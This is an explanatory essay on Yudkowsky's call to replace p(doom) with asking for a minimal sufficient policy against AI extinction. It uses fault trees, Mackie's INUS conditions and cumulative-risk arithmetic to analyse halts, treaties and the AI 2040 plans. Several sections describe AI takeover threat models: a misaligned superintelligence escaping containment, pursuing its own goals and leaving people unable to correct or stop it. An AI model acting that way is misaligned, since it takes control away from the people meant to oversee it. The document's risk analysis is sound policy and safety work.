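# Whether a Single Sufficient Policy Can Prevent Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

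## The question and where it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. People often compare their views on this risk by stating their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI. In a thread on the social network X, Yudkowsky asked them to stop and to compare answers to this question instead: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" In late 2025, a member of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, copied the full thread into a post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, and commenters argued about the question at length.

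A policy here is a rule or course of action that some actor could carry out, such as a treaty, a law or a company's decision to stop a project. Roughly, a policy is sufficient if carrying it out would prevent the disaster, and necessary if nothing else would prevent it. One commenter doubted that any policy is both. Yudkowsky's own answer is a worldwide halt to developing more capable general AI.

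Yudkowsky's views matter to the debate even where people reject them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has him as a central figure but has no standard argument for a critic to answer. One way to get at the missing arguments is to ask people what they would do, which leads them to explain why they think it would work.

### The terms and the dangers

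Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. Many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system roughly as capable as people at all these tasks, and some of them expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. This is difficult because developers don't write a model's goals directly. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, and more than one underlying aim can produce a good score. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, describes most language models of late 2025 as pretty well aligned, despite some issues, but still treats the general problem as open. Transformer's *No,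 alignment isn't solved* argues that both views can hold because researchers had so far worked on the easy version of the problem, with models that were not really superhuman. People can check much of what such a model does, but they could not count on doing so with a system far more capable than they are.

If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. A LessWrong commenter described the same fear as humanity losing a competition for control of the future to an AI with totally different values.

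Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In 100 days of uninterrupted work (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), a cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute interests policymakers because large training runs need many chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

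Arguments about AI policy involve four catastrophes: loss of control, misuse, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in. Yudkowsky has loss of control in mind. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm on a huge scale, for instance by designing a pathogen. A great-power war could start if a nuclear-armed state feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI and struck first. Authoritarian lock-in is a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, because a ruler who can replace soldiers, police and censors with machines no longer depends on people who might refuse an order. Yudkowsky's question mentions only extinction, but lock-in and some forms of loss of control could leave everybody alive, so a policy that answers the question as worded might do nothing about either.

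The question matters in practice if the danger is close. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if developers reach smarter-than-human AI this decade, and gives human extinction as the expected outcome if they build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also describes governments and voters as unprepared for the pace of AI development. The question still matters under less pessimistic forecasts. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher interviewed by Transformer, found current models better aligned than he had expected, yet the low end of his range for existential risk was 5%.

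### Five complaints about p(doom)

Yudkowsky wants to replace the habit of citing p(doom), a term that Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces to an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, the online community to which LessWrong belongs. The term became prominent after AI researchers signed an open letter about the technology's dangers in 2023. Cosmos Institute puts Yudkowsky's p(doom) at roughly 95 to 100 percent and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at around 10 to 20 percent.

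The LessWrong member who reposted the thread had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the concept of p(doom), and was surprised to find him attacking it. Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up dates at parties for when AI would arrive, and that just as they seemed to listen, they took up p(doom), which he thinks fills the same psychological role.

His first complaint is that an estimate has to be conditional on action to be useful. Suppose Ann thinks extinction is 10% likely if governments halt AI development and 90% likely if they do not, and she gives a halt an even chance. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Ben thinks extinction is 50% likely whatever governments do. Their overall figures are the same, but only Ann has a reason to campaign for a halt.

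Ann and Ben also illustrate a wider complaint, that people with the same p(doom) may have very different models of how things work. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* compared the number to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven will probably assume that they agree, although their data may not overlap at all. Before they spoke, they at least knew that they were ignorant of each other's data. Often the two speakers are not even thinking of the same event. Other commenters pointed out that "doom" may mean an AI takeover, human extinction, or the loss of all value in the future, and that the probabilities of these can differ considerably. Someone who gives 50% to a takeover and 20% to extinction might offer 45% as a rough p(doom), and a casual listener could hear that as a 45% chance that everyone dies.

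Yudkowsky's third point is that people hold these judgements in their heads as rough log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)): 0 for an even chance, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%. Equal steps on this scale correspond to equally strong evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by 1.5 moves one person from 50% to 60% but another only from 99% to about 99.3%. Someone can feel sure that the outlook is bad, and that last month's news made it worse, without any sense of whether the odds are ten to one (91%) or a thousand to one (99.9%). Yudkowsky says that forcing the intuition into such terms may do violence to a person's own mind, and that he does not do it to his. This seems hard to reconcile with the figure that Cosmos Institute reports for him.

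An X user called Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky himself was to blame. Orthonormal saw p(doom) as a predictable outgrowth of *Death with Dignity*, Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day essay, which described humanity's success in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting to change the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. It is unclear whether p(doom) grew out of the essay, since a LessWrong commenter remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for p(doom) before the essay appeared.

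The next complaint, from Yudkowsky, is that others demand a p(doom) from people even though most lack even elementary practice in calibration and prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and people get better at this by making many forecasts and checking them. Practice would be of limited help with p(doom), because there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence to check an estimate against. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before their sixth birthday. Anybody with the same records could check his calculation.

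Finally, Yudkowsky thinks people use the number to signal which camp they belong to, like a "weird astrological sign". He would rather they think about the factual questions without social pressure, and only at the very end use their answers to make a guess about the future. The AI researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his own figure for related reasons. He said that he had little confidence in any answer he could give, and that routinely asking people for snap estimates makes the figures look more important than they are.

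Several people defended giving a p(doom), at least in part. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people mean different things by the term and copy one another's estimates, and it does not recommend spreading the concept. But it argues that conversations usually move on from the figure to the reasons, especially why AI is or is not likely to kill everyone, and that much of the copying would happen even if nobody stated a probability. One LessWrong commenter had seen Yudkowsky object to numbers many times, but had never read a longer defence of his view that weighed the drawbacks of numbers against the added clarity and the chance to check several estimates for consistency. Another thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, and said that the most valuable numbers are probabilities of a bad outcome given certain facts about misalignment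 and a certain strategy for reducing the risk.

That last suggestion answers the complaint about action while keeping the numbers, since Ann can report both 10% and 90%. The gap between the two figures also reveals much of her model, because it shows how much she thinks a halt would achieve. The case against a single unconditional figure is therefore strong, while the case against using probabilities at all rests mainly on Yudkowsky's report of how his own mind works and on the bad habits of people at parties. The member who reposted the thread reached a similar position, advising people to give ranges where they lack a well-calibrated belief and to separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. A commenter objected to the wording "present techniques" because developers will use the techniques available when they build it,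 so an estimate tied to today's could greatly overstate the danger.

### Asking for a policy instead

One commenter offered a small piece of evidence that discussing policies works better. He and another man had been arguing unproductively about the value of free speech, but when he described the mechanisms he would like to see on social media, they quickly agreed on what to do. He expected conversations about AI to become more productive too if people were asked for their preferred policies. Another commenter defended the question by comparing it to asking what it would take to fix a broken door. "Replace the hinge" is a helpful answer because it identifies the cause of the trouble, and adding a probability that the new hinge will work helps little.

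Both examples involve easier problems than AI does. The two men could apparently want the same rules for social media while disagreeing about the principle behind them. Disputes about AI are often about facts, such as how soon a dangerous system will arrive and whether anyone can make it safe, and two people who disagree on those facts may find no policy they both support. A commenter replied to the door example that repairs are vastly easier than predictions. Still, even a failed attempt to agree on a policy can be informative, because each person has to say what the policy would stop and how.

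The question also takes more effort to answer. Most people already have some implicit sense of how worried they are, and a p(doom) fits into a tweet or a shouted conversation at a house party, but few people have a policy ready. The member who reposted the thread liked the question and counted "nothing" as an acceptable answer, but found it noticeably harder than p(doom) and much more opinionated in its framing. Changing the question also doesn't remove the social pressure that Yudkowsky dislikes, since people can say "I want a halt" to signal which group they belong to as easily as they can say "95%".

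The fullest criticism in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* came from a commenter named 1a3orn, who had long disliked p(doom) but thought the question proposed to replace it also had serious problems. What follows is organised around three of 1a3orn's objections. The first is that the question does not say whose policy it means. It could be a United Nations treaty, the rules of American regulators, a foundation's grant-making, or a change of behaviour magically transferred into the heads of the top twenty people at the top twenty AI laboratories. The second is that the most realistic protection might be several measures that are sufficient only in combination, and that searching for a single decisive one draws attention towards dramatic actions. The third is that any answer depends on the speaker's model of AI development, including assumptions about how fast AI advances, what it needs and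 who builds it. 1a3orn therefore thought that the question, like p(doom), focuses attention on a conclusion when people disagree about the premises. 1a3orn allowed that it might help people form a coalition, but not that it would help them understand what is really going on.

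## Necessary, sufficient and minimal policies

The words "minimum", "necessary" and "sufficient" in Yudkowsky's question mean different things. Suppose the goal is to keep the risk of a stated catastrophe at or below a stated level for a stated period. A policy is sufficient if carrying it out achieves the goal. It is necessary if nobody can achieve the goal without it. A sufficient policy is minimal if removing any part of it would make it insufficient. The minimum policy is the least burdensome of the minimal ones.

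If a town can stop its floods either by raising the river wall or by digging a relief channel, each policy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the ground is solid rock and nobody can dig a channel, raising the wall is both sufficient and necessary. In general, a sufficient policy is also necessary only if every way of reaching the goal includes it.

A commenter in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* doubted that any AI policy is both necessary and sufficient, unless "policy" can mean a long list of alternatives, such as doing any of 13 things that might work, or something very vague, such as solving both halves of the problem. Neither kind of policy helps much. For example, a town council trying to prevent floods can't carry out "raise the wall or dig the channel" without choosing between them, and the one it chooses won't be necessary because the other would also work. "Stop the floods"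 is both necessary and sufficient, but it doesn't specify what engineers should build.

The commenter proposed asking instead for "a minimal sufficient policy", with "a" because there may be several. In the town example, the wall and the channel are each minimal sufficient policies, while doing both is sufficient but not minimal.

Someone else in the thread remarked that "minimum" seems redundant with "necessary", which is right on the strict definitions. If a sufficient policy is necessary, every other sufficient policy contains it, so none of them can be less burdensome. But by "necessary" Yudkowsky may have meant only that the policy should contain nothing unnecessary. He would then be asking for a minimal sufficient policy, and "minimum" would add that he wants the least burdensome one.

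Another participant did not want anyone to think about minimum policies at all, and saw no virtue in doing only the minimum to prevent extinction. This is sensible advice, since safeguards sometimes fail and it may be worth having more than one. Asking for a minimal policy is still a good way to compare views, because each part that a person refuses to drop points to a danger they think the rest of the policy would not stop.

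### Cut sets and path sets

Reliability engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers were analysing a ballistic missile. A fault tree has the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it below. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any event below it does.

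A cut set is a group of events that together cause the accident, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would do so. A minimal path set is a smallest group of events whose prevention rules the accident out. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, illustrate both with a reactor that gets its water through one valve and two pumps, either of which is enough. The water stops if the valve fails closed (C), or if pump 1 fails (A) and pump 2 fails (B). With + for "or" and · for "and", the accident T is

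T = C + A·B

The minimal cut sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}. To find the path sets, they negate the equation, with a prime for "does not happen". An "or" is false only if both sides are false, and an "and" is false if either side is, so

T′ = C′·(A′ + B′) = C′·A′ + C′·B′

The water keeps flowing if the valve (C) stays open and pump 1 (A) or pump 2 (B) runs, so the minimal path sets are {C, A} and {C, B}.

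A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. In the reactor, this is the valve, and keeping it open is necessary because C appears in both path sets. A single sufficient measure is a minimal path set with one member. It exists exactly when one preventable event belongs to every minimal cut set, because a cut set causes failure only if all its members happen. The reactor has no such event, since the valve is not in {A, B} and neither pump is in {C}.

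The same method works for AI. Assume for simplicity that a measure either prevents an event or does not, and take four events:

- a: a developer carries out a training run above the dangerous scale
- b: alignment of the new model fails
- c: someone steals the new model and misuses it
- d: a small group seizes power with the new model

Suppose the training run leads to catastrophe if any of the other three events also happens. The minimal cut sets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, which gives

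T = a·(b + c + d) and T′ = a′ + b′·c′·d′

Preventing the training run (*a*) is sufficient because *a* belongs to every cut set. Allowing the run but preventing *b*, *c* and *d* is also sufficient, which means aligning the model, protecting it from thieves and stopping any small group from seizing power with it. Neither policy is necessary, because each is sufficient without the other, and both are minimal.

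Which policy is the minimum depends on cost. Suppose, in made-up units, that preventing the run costs 60, including the benefits that people give up, and that preventing b, c and d costs 30, 15 and 25, or 70 in total. Preventing the run is then the minimum policy. If a research advance halves the cost of alignment, preventing b costs 15 and the total falls to 55, so preventing b, c and d becomes the minimum policy, although the tree is unchanged. Two people who agree on every cause of the catastrophe can therefore name different minimum policies if they estimate the costs differently.

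Now add a danger that needs no new training run. Let e be that an existing model helps someone design a pathogen, and f that biological defences fail. The new cut set {e, f} has no member in common with the others, so no single measure suffices any more. The negated equation becomes

T′ = (a′ + b′·c′·d′)·(e′ + f′)

Multiplying this out gives four minimal path sets: {a, e}, {a, f}, {b, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, f}. Anyone who wants to stop the training run must now also do something about existing models or biological defences. None of the six preventive measures is necessary either, because none appears in all four path sets.

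Preventing one event is both necessary and sufficient only if that event would cause the catastrophe by itself and nothing else could cause it without that event. If we again leave the pathogen aside, this holds for someone who is certain that alignment will fail. The training run alone is then enough for catastrophe, the cut sets reduce to {a}, and stopping the run is both necessary and sufficient. A LessWrong commenter reasoned in much this way, fearing that AGI is within reach, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that aligning it robustly enough is impossible in principle. The commenter concluded that the choice was essentially binary, since either someone builds AGI or nobody does. Taken strictly, Yudkowsky's question has an answer for people who believe this, but not for people who think that alignment might succeed and that the other dangers are manageable.

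The same commenter thought that if AGI turned out to be easy to build, there might be no sufficient policy. In fault-tree terms, {a} would still be a path set, but nobody could prevent a.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. In their model, catastrophe requires six conditions. Superintelligence must be possible through self-improvement, people must build the "seed AI" that starts the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting unsafely. All six conditions belong to a single cut set, so removing any one of them is sufficient to prevent the catastrophe, and no particular one has to be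 removed.

This seems to offer six single sufficient policies, but some of them are outside anyone's control. No government can decide whether self-improvement could lead to superintelligence, and nobody can count on an AI to correct its own goals. The remaining conditions are broad. Barrett and Baum say that projects could build a seed AI in various ways, and a policy would have to stop all of them. They consider a review board that could disallow risky projects, but warn that a board set up by one country may be unable to review research in others and could overlook secret projects.

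The list also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without committing to this view, that an AI with the power to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who disagrees would delete the three conditions about goals and deterrence, because the catastrophe would have happened before the AI's goals mattered. Giving the AI safe goals would then no longer be sufficient.

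In a standard fault tree, preventing one failure never causes the accident. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a tree without this property often contains a modelling error. Such a tree could still describe AI policy accurately. Barrett and Baum suggest that people might keep up with AI by enhancing their own abilities, for instance with brain-computer interfaces, but that enhanced people might also create an unsafe superintelligence. Adding a measure like this to a sufficient package of policies could make the package insufficient.

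A fault tree can also leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical methods of this kind assume analysts can identify most failures in advance. That assumption is reasonable for engineered systems with well-understood components, but it is poorly suited to language models, which work in open-ended settings, make decisions by an opaque process and can fail in ways that hide their errors. They also describe a newer approach in which assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and areas of impact, instead of starting from familiar scenarios. This approach should reduce omissions, though it can't guarantee that none remain.

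In the pathogen example, an analyst who left out {e, f} would have called stopping the training run sufficient. Discovering another cut set can overturn a claim that a policy is sufficient, but not a claim that it is insufficient. Discovering a new remedy can overturn a claim that a policy is necessary. For example, someone who thinks a halt is the only way to survive would have to give up that claim if researchers found a reliable method of alignment, but not if they found another way for AI to kill people.

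### What a partial measure contributes

Protecting a new model from thieves prevents only c. It is neither sufficient nor necessary in the examples above, but the package that prevents b, c and d would fail without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie described this kind of condition precisely in *Causes and Conditions* (1965).

Mackie gave the example of a house fire that experts say was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit could not have caused the fire alone, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, and the others would not have started the fire without the short circuit. The combination was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove might also have started a fire. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary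 but sufficient.

He wrote the general case as "ABC or DEF or GHI or …", where each group of letters is a minimal sufficient condition. If the result has a necessary and sufficient condition, the whole formula is that condition. The list of alternatives that the LessWrong commenter found "kinda weird" as a policy is therefore the normal form of such a condition. It is weird only as an instruction, because someone still has to choose an alternative.

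Mackie's definition was meant to explain why things happen, but it also fits measures that prevent them. Protecting the model from theft is insufficient by itself, but it is a necessary part of the package that prevents b, c and d. That package is sufficient but unnecessary, because stopping the training run would also work.

A "necessary part" of a package may still be replaceable, which is why Mackie distinguished non-redundant parts from strictly indispensable ones. In the package {a, e}, developers stop the dangerous training run and keep existing models from helping to design pathogens. The package fails without the work on existing models, but stronger biological defences could replace that work, which gives {a, f}. The fact that {a, e} needs safeguards on existing models therefore does not show that safety needs them.

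But some partial measures are necessary. Mackie gives the yellow fever virus as an example of a cause that is necessary but not sufficient. Nobody gets yellow fever without it, but some people are immune. Preventing e through safeguards on existing models would likewise be necessary but not sufficient if biological defences were certain to fail. The cut set {e, f} would then reduce to {e}, and the minimal path sets would be {a, e} and {b, c, d, e}, so every sufficient policy would have to prevent e and at least one other event.

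Mackie also considered the objection that almost nothing is sufficient in an absolute sense. A short circuit beside inflammable material will not burn a house down if a nuclear explosion destroys the Earth a moment later. He replied that people look for causes within a "causal field", a background they take for granted, and that such an explosion lies outside it. It is largely arbitrary whether a feature counts as part of the field or as one of the conditions, but it cannot be both.

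Someone who thinks alignment research might succeed sees its failure as a condition that a policy could remove. Stopping the training run looks necessary to someone who is certain the research will fail, because they treat that failure as a fixed background condition. An answer to Yudkowsky's question is incomplete unless the speaker states their assumptions, such as whether countries that sign a treaty will obey it.

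### Whether "X and Y" is one policy

1a3orn's second objection was that several policies might be sufficient only in combination, while Yudkowsky asked for one. Someone in the thread replied that if X and Y are policies, "X and Y" is generally accepted to be a policy too, so a jointly sufficient set should be an acceptable answer. This works as a defence of the question, because Yudkowsky's wording allows someone who favours {a, f} to answer "stop the training run and strengthen biological defences". It does less to address 1a3orn's worry that the question draws attention towards dramatic actions, because people who are free to name a package may still choose one big measure.

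It also makes the word "single" meaningless. If "and" can join any measures into one policy, then every path set is a single policy, even one with forty members. The claim that a single policy could prevent catastrophe would then mean only that some combination of actions could, which few people who think catastrophe is avoidable would deny. A stronger claim requires a rule for what counts as one policy.

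One possibility is to count instruments, meaning separate rules or programmes such as a ban, a security standard or a research fund. Another is to count the decisions needed to adopt them, such as votes and ratifications. It is also possible to count implementers, the actors who each have to do their part. The three rules can give very different results:

| What is adopted | Instruments | Decisions | Implementers |
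|---|---|---|---|
| One country passes a single act containing three safety rules | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One country passes the same three rules in separate acts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten countries ratify a treaty with one ban | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The number of instruments in a policy depends on how finely someone divides it, although counting them fits ordinary speech, in which a ban sounds like one policy. A ban on large training runs needs a definition of "large", inspections and penalties, which could count as one instrument or several. Vesely and colleagues tell engineers to fix a limit of resolution before they start, because an analyst could divide a telephone into its screws, or even its atoms. Similarly, event a could be split into separate training runs in ten countries. Stopping it would then take ten measures, although the danger would be the same.

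Counting decisions is a better guide to political difficulty, because any vote can be lost. This rule also excludes some vague answers, because a legislature can decide to fund alignment research but cannot decide that the research will succeed. However, politicians can put unrelated measures into one bill, and the count then reflects parliamentary procedure more than the measures themselves. It is also unclear how to count a programme that needs a new budget every year.

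Counting implementers is harder to manipulate, because redrafting a policy doesn't change how many governments must carry it out. It also fits a technical meaning of "policy" that 1a3orn mentioned in the thread, a mapping from states to actions, which is a complete plan for what an actor will do in each situation. An actor has only one such plan at a time, however many rules it contains, so "X and Y" is one policy if the same actor carries out both and two if different actors do.

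This rule also has gaps. A government with forty difficult tasks counts the same as a government with one, and ten countries that hand enforcement to a common body could count as ten actors or as one. It is still the most useful of the three for testing whether a single policy could be enough, because needing other people's cooperation is an obstacle however the policy is worded. Under this rule, a worldwide halt that many governments must each enforce counts as many policies, and a long list of safety rules that one government can impose alone counts as one.

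## How low the risk must go, and for how long

No policy can reduce the risk from advanced AI to exactly zero, so "prevent extinction" has to mean something weaker than a guarantee. One commenter in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* could not tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. The commenter also thought that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them.

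The comparison with replacing a broken door's hinge was a reply to this objection. The objector accepted that nothing in life is certain, but thought that probabilities often just add mental effort.

Another participant considered this the wrong comparison, and gave the example of asking in 1875, 1920, 1945 or 2025 for the minimum necessary and sufficient policy to stop Germany invading France in the next 50 years. This participant would rather ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

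Germany did invade France in 1914 and 1940, within 50 years of the first two dates. Someone answering in 1920 might have pointed to the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men. An army that small could hardly have conquered France, so the limit might have been sufficient for as long as Germany obeyed it. But Hitler openly abandoned it in 1935, and Germany invaded five years later. Preventing extinction with a policy differs from fixing a door by replacing its hinge, because governments and companies sometimes look for ways around a rule, and nobody can try again after extinction. The two participants agree that an answer should explain how a policy works, but the German example shows that it should also cover how likely the policy is to fail and how long it has to last.

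### Adding a risk level and a period

Anyone who applies the definition of a sufficient policy has to choose r, the highest risk they will accept, and T, the period they care about.

The choice of r also affects which policies are necessary. Suppose the world has only three options, with made-up 50-year risks of 3% for a halt, 20% for a slowdown and 60% for an unrestricted race. If r is 50%, the halt and the slowdown are both sufficient, so neither is necessary. If r is 10%, only the halt is sufficient, so it is also necessary. If r is 1%, no option is sufficient. In this example, Yudkowsky's question therefore has a strict answer only if r is at least 3% and less than 20%.

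Two people who accept all three estimates can disagree about whether a halt is necessary if they tolerate different amounts of risk. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds an "unacceptable risk" of catastrophe in every course it considers except a halt. That judgement depends on how much risk MIRI is willing to accept as well as on what it predicts.

It is unclear what level of risk Yudkowsky has in mind. A LessWrong commenter remembered him saying that he would accept any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but could not find the source. Another thought "prevent extinction" should mean what a reasonable person would take it to mean, and suggested that the risk from AI should be no higher than roughly the background risk of nuclear war.

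This standard is demanding if it refers to the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone, since some people would probably survive most nuclear wars. It is looser if it refers to the chance that a nuclear war happens at all. Either way, people would first have to agree on how large the nuclear risk is, which is disputed.

A third suggestion, which avoids numbers, is that Yudkowsky wants a policy after which the speaker would no longer rank preventing extinction "or similar" from AGI at or near the top of civilisation's priorities. The person who suggested this also offered a version in which the speaker stops worrying that humanity will lose control of the future to an AGI this century. They recognised that neither version would suit someone who expects some kind of AI takeover in every future, because no policy would then let people stop working on the problem.

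One commenter objected that large problems rarely stop being priorities. In Yudkowsky's fiction, the civilisation of dath ilan responds adequately to the danger from AI, yet it still seems to the commenter to spend a significant fraction of its resources on AI safety. The commenter proposed asking instead for a policy after which *improving AI policy* would no longer be the top priority of wise governments. This version allows a government to keep spending heavily on a policy that already works.

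A drawback of both versions is that AI's rank depends on other problems. If a pandemic started tomorrow, AI might fall to second place even though the risk from AI had not changed. AI might also fall because people had run out of ways to reduce the risk, which would be a strange reason to call a policy sufficient. A target level of risk avoids these difficulties, but people then have to estimate the risk.

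### Risk that builds up over the years

A risk level means little without a stated time period. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* charts individuals' p(doom) estimates beside industrial safety limits and warns that the two are not equivalent. The industrial limits apply to each year or each event, while p(doom) is a single probability for the whole of civilisation.

To convert a yearly risk into a total, let h be the probability of catastrophe in any year, given that it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The total risk is therefore

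R = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the annual risk of catastrophe, h, is 1% and the period, T, is 50 years, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

The equation can also be solved for the yearly risk that keeps the total at r, which is h = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/T). Keeping the 50-year total to 1% requires a yearly risk of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The highest yearly risks for some other choices are:

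| Total risk accepted | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.69% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.020% | 0.010% |

The thread's two numerical standards may be closer than they seem, because one could refer to the risk in a single year and the other to the risk over a lifetime. One participant was surprised that anybody would attribute the nuclear-war standard to Yudkowsky if he would accept a 50% chance of doom. But if the background risk of nuclear war were, for illustration, 1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after 69 years.

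If the yearly risk never falls, the total risk approaches 100% as the period grows, however small the yearly risk is. So a policy can be sufficient indefinitely only if it makes the yearly risk keep falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 14%.

Assuming a constant yearly risk works for dangers that recur, such as theft of a powerful model or a country secretly breaking a treaty. It works poorly if most of the risk comes at once, when someone first builds superintelligence. The risk over a given period then depends mainly on whether the period includes that event and how well people have prepared for it.

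### Buying time

Suppose a halt lasts for D years with a yearly risk of h, after which developers build superintelligence with a probability q of catastrophe. The total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − h)^D × (1 − q)

If a halt lasts 20 years and leaves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over the whole halt is about 2%. If the race then resumes and has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 51%. If researchers use the 20 years to cut that chance to 5%, the total is 6.9%. For someone who accepts a 10% risk, the halt is sufficient by itself over the 20 years, but over a period that includes the building of superintelligence it is sufficient only together with the research. A permanent halt with the same yearly risk would not need the research at first, but its total risk would pass 10% after about 105 years.

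In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to one reader, AI Futures Project expects that any treaty to slow AI will eventually collapse, so it favours slowing only insofar as alignment research can advance faster than AI in general. The ten-year delay would do little to reduce the final risk if nobody made progress on alignment.

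Another reader valued delay even without a plan for using it. He thought any extra time might allow "some miracle" to save humanity, and his guess at what it might be was the arrival of space aliens. This is a reason to prefer delay, but it gives no reason to expect q to be much lower when the delay ends.

A more definite proposal was to spend the time making people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide what to do about superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors doubted that this would work in time, because he thought it very unlikely that the whole population would gain much intelligence even within 60 years. He also worried that people with enhanced abilities might race to build superintelligence themselves. A plan that needs 60 years requires a halt that lasts at least as long, so anyone who calls the halt sufficient also has to say how long it will hold, what people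 will do in the meantime, and how they will tell when it is safe to end it.

### Comparing strategies by degree

People can estimate the risk under each strategy and look for the best way to reduce it, rather than asking which policies are sufficient. One participant in the LessWrong thread described doing this constantly, for example by considering what would happen if a responsible company had a three-year lead. This participant also wanted to know whether to focus on worlds that follow something like "Plan A" or "Plan D".

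*AI 2040* uses these labels for a range of strategies. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises them roughly as follows:

- **Plan A:** the United States makes a deal with China to slow AI development, and each side can check that the other is complying.
- **Plan B:** the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** the leading developer uses up its lead.
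- **Plan D:** developers race to superintelligence, which thezvi thinks is mostly still happening.
- **Plan S:** governments shut development down.

A graded comparison can change someone's priorities. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the risk is 50% under Plan D and 15% under Plan A, and that Plan D has a 60% chance of happening. A group of researchers could reduce the risk under Plan D from 50% to 45%, which would lower the overall risk by 0.6 × 5, or 3 percentage points. A group of campaigners could move 5 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, which would lower the overall risk by 0.05 × 35, or 1.75 points.

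Someone who accepts a 20% risk and wants a sufficient policy would support the campaigners, because Plan D is still insufficient even after the researchers' work. But the researchers would do more to prevent a catastrophe. The campaigners would do more if they could move 10 points instead of 5, which would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in remarks quoted by thezvi that Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because incomplete or badly executed versions would still help. A poor version might leave the risk above any level that people have chosen and still be much safer than a race.

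But the estimates for each strategy are one person's judgements, and people disagree widely about the risk. A reader of *AI 2040* put the probability of extinction or the loss of any real human control at 98% if the major laboratories continue roughly as they have. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. A forecasting record settles only part of this disagreement. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, which is good evidence that he can predict developments a year ahead but weaker evidence that he can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

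People may find it easier to agree on a ranking of the plans than on probabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written and has more hope for Plan S, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, but one of its authors told a critic that Plan S might be better. Soares and the *AI 2040* team all have reason to oppose Plan D, whatever probabilities they would give.

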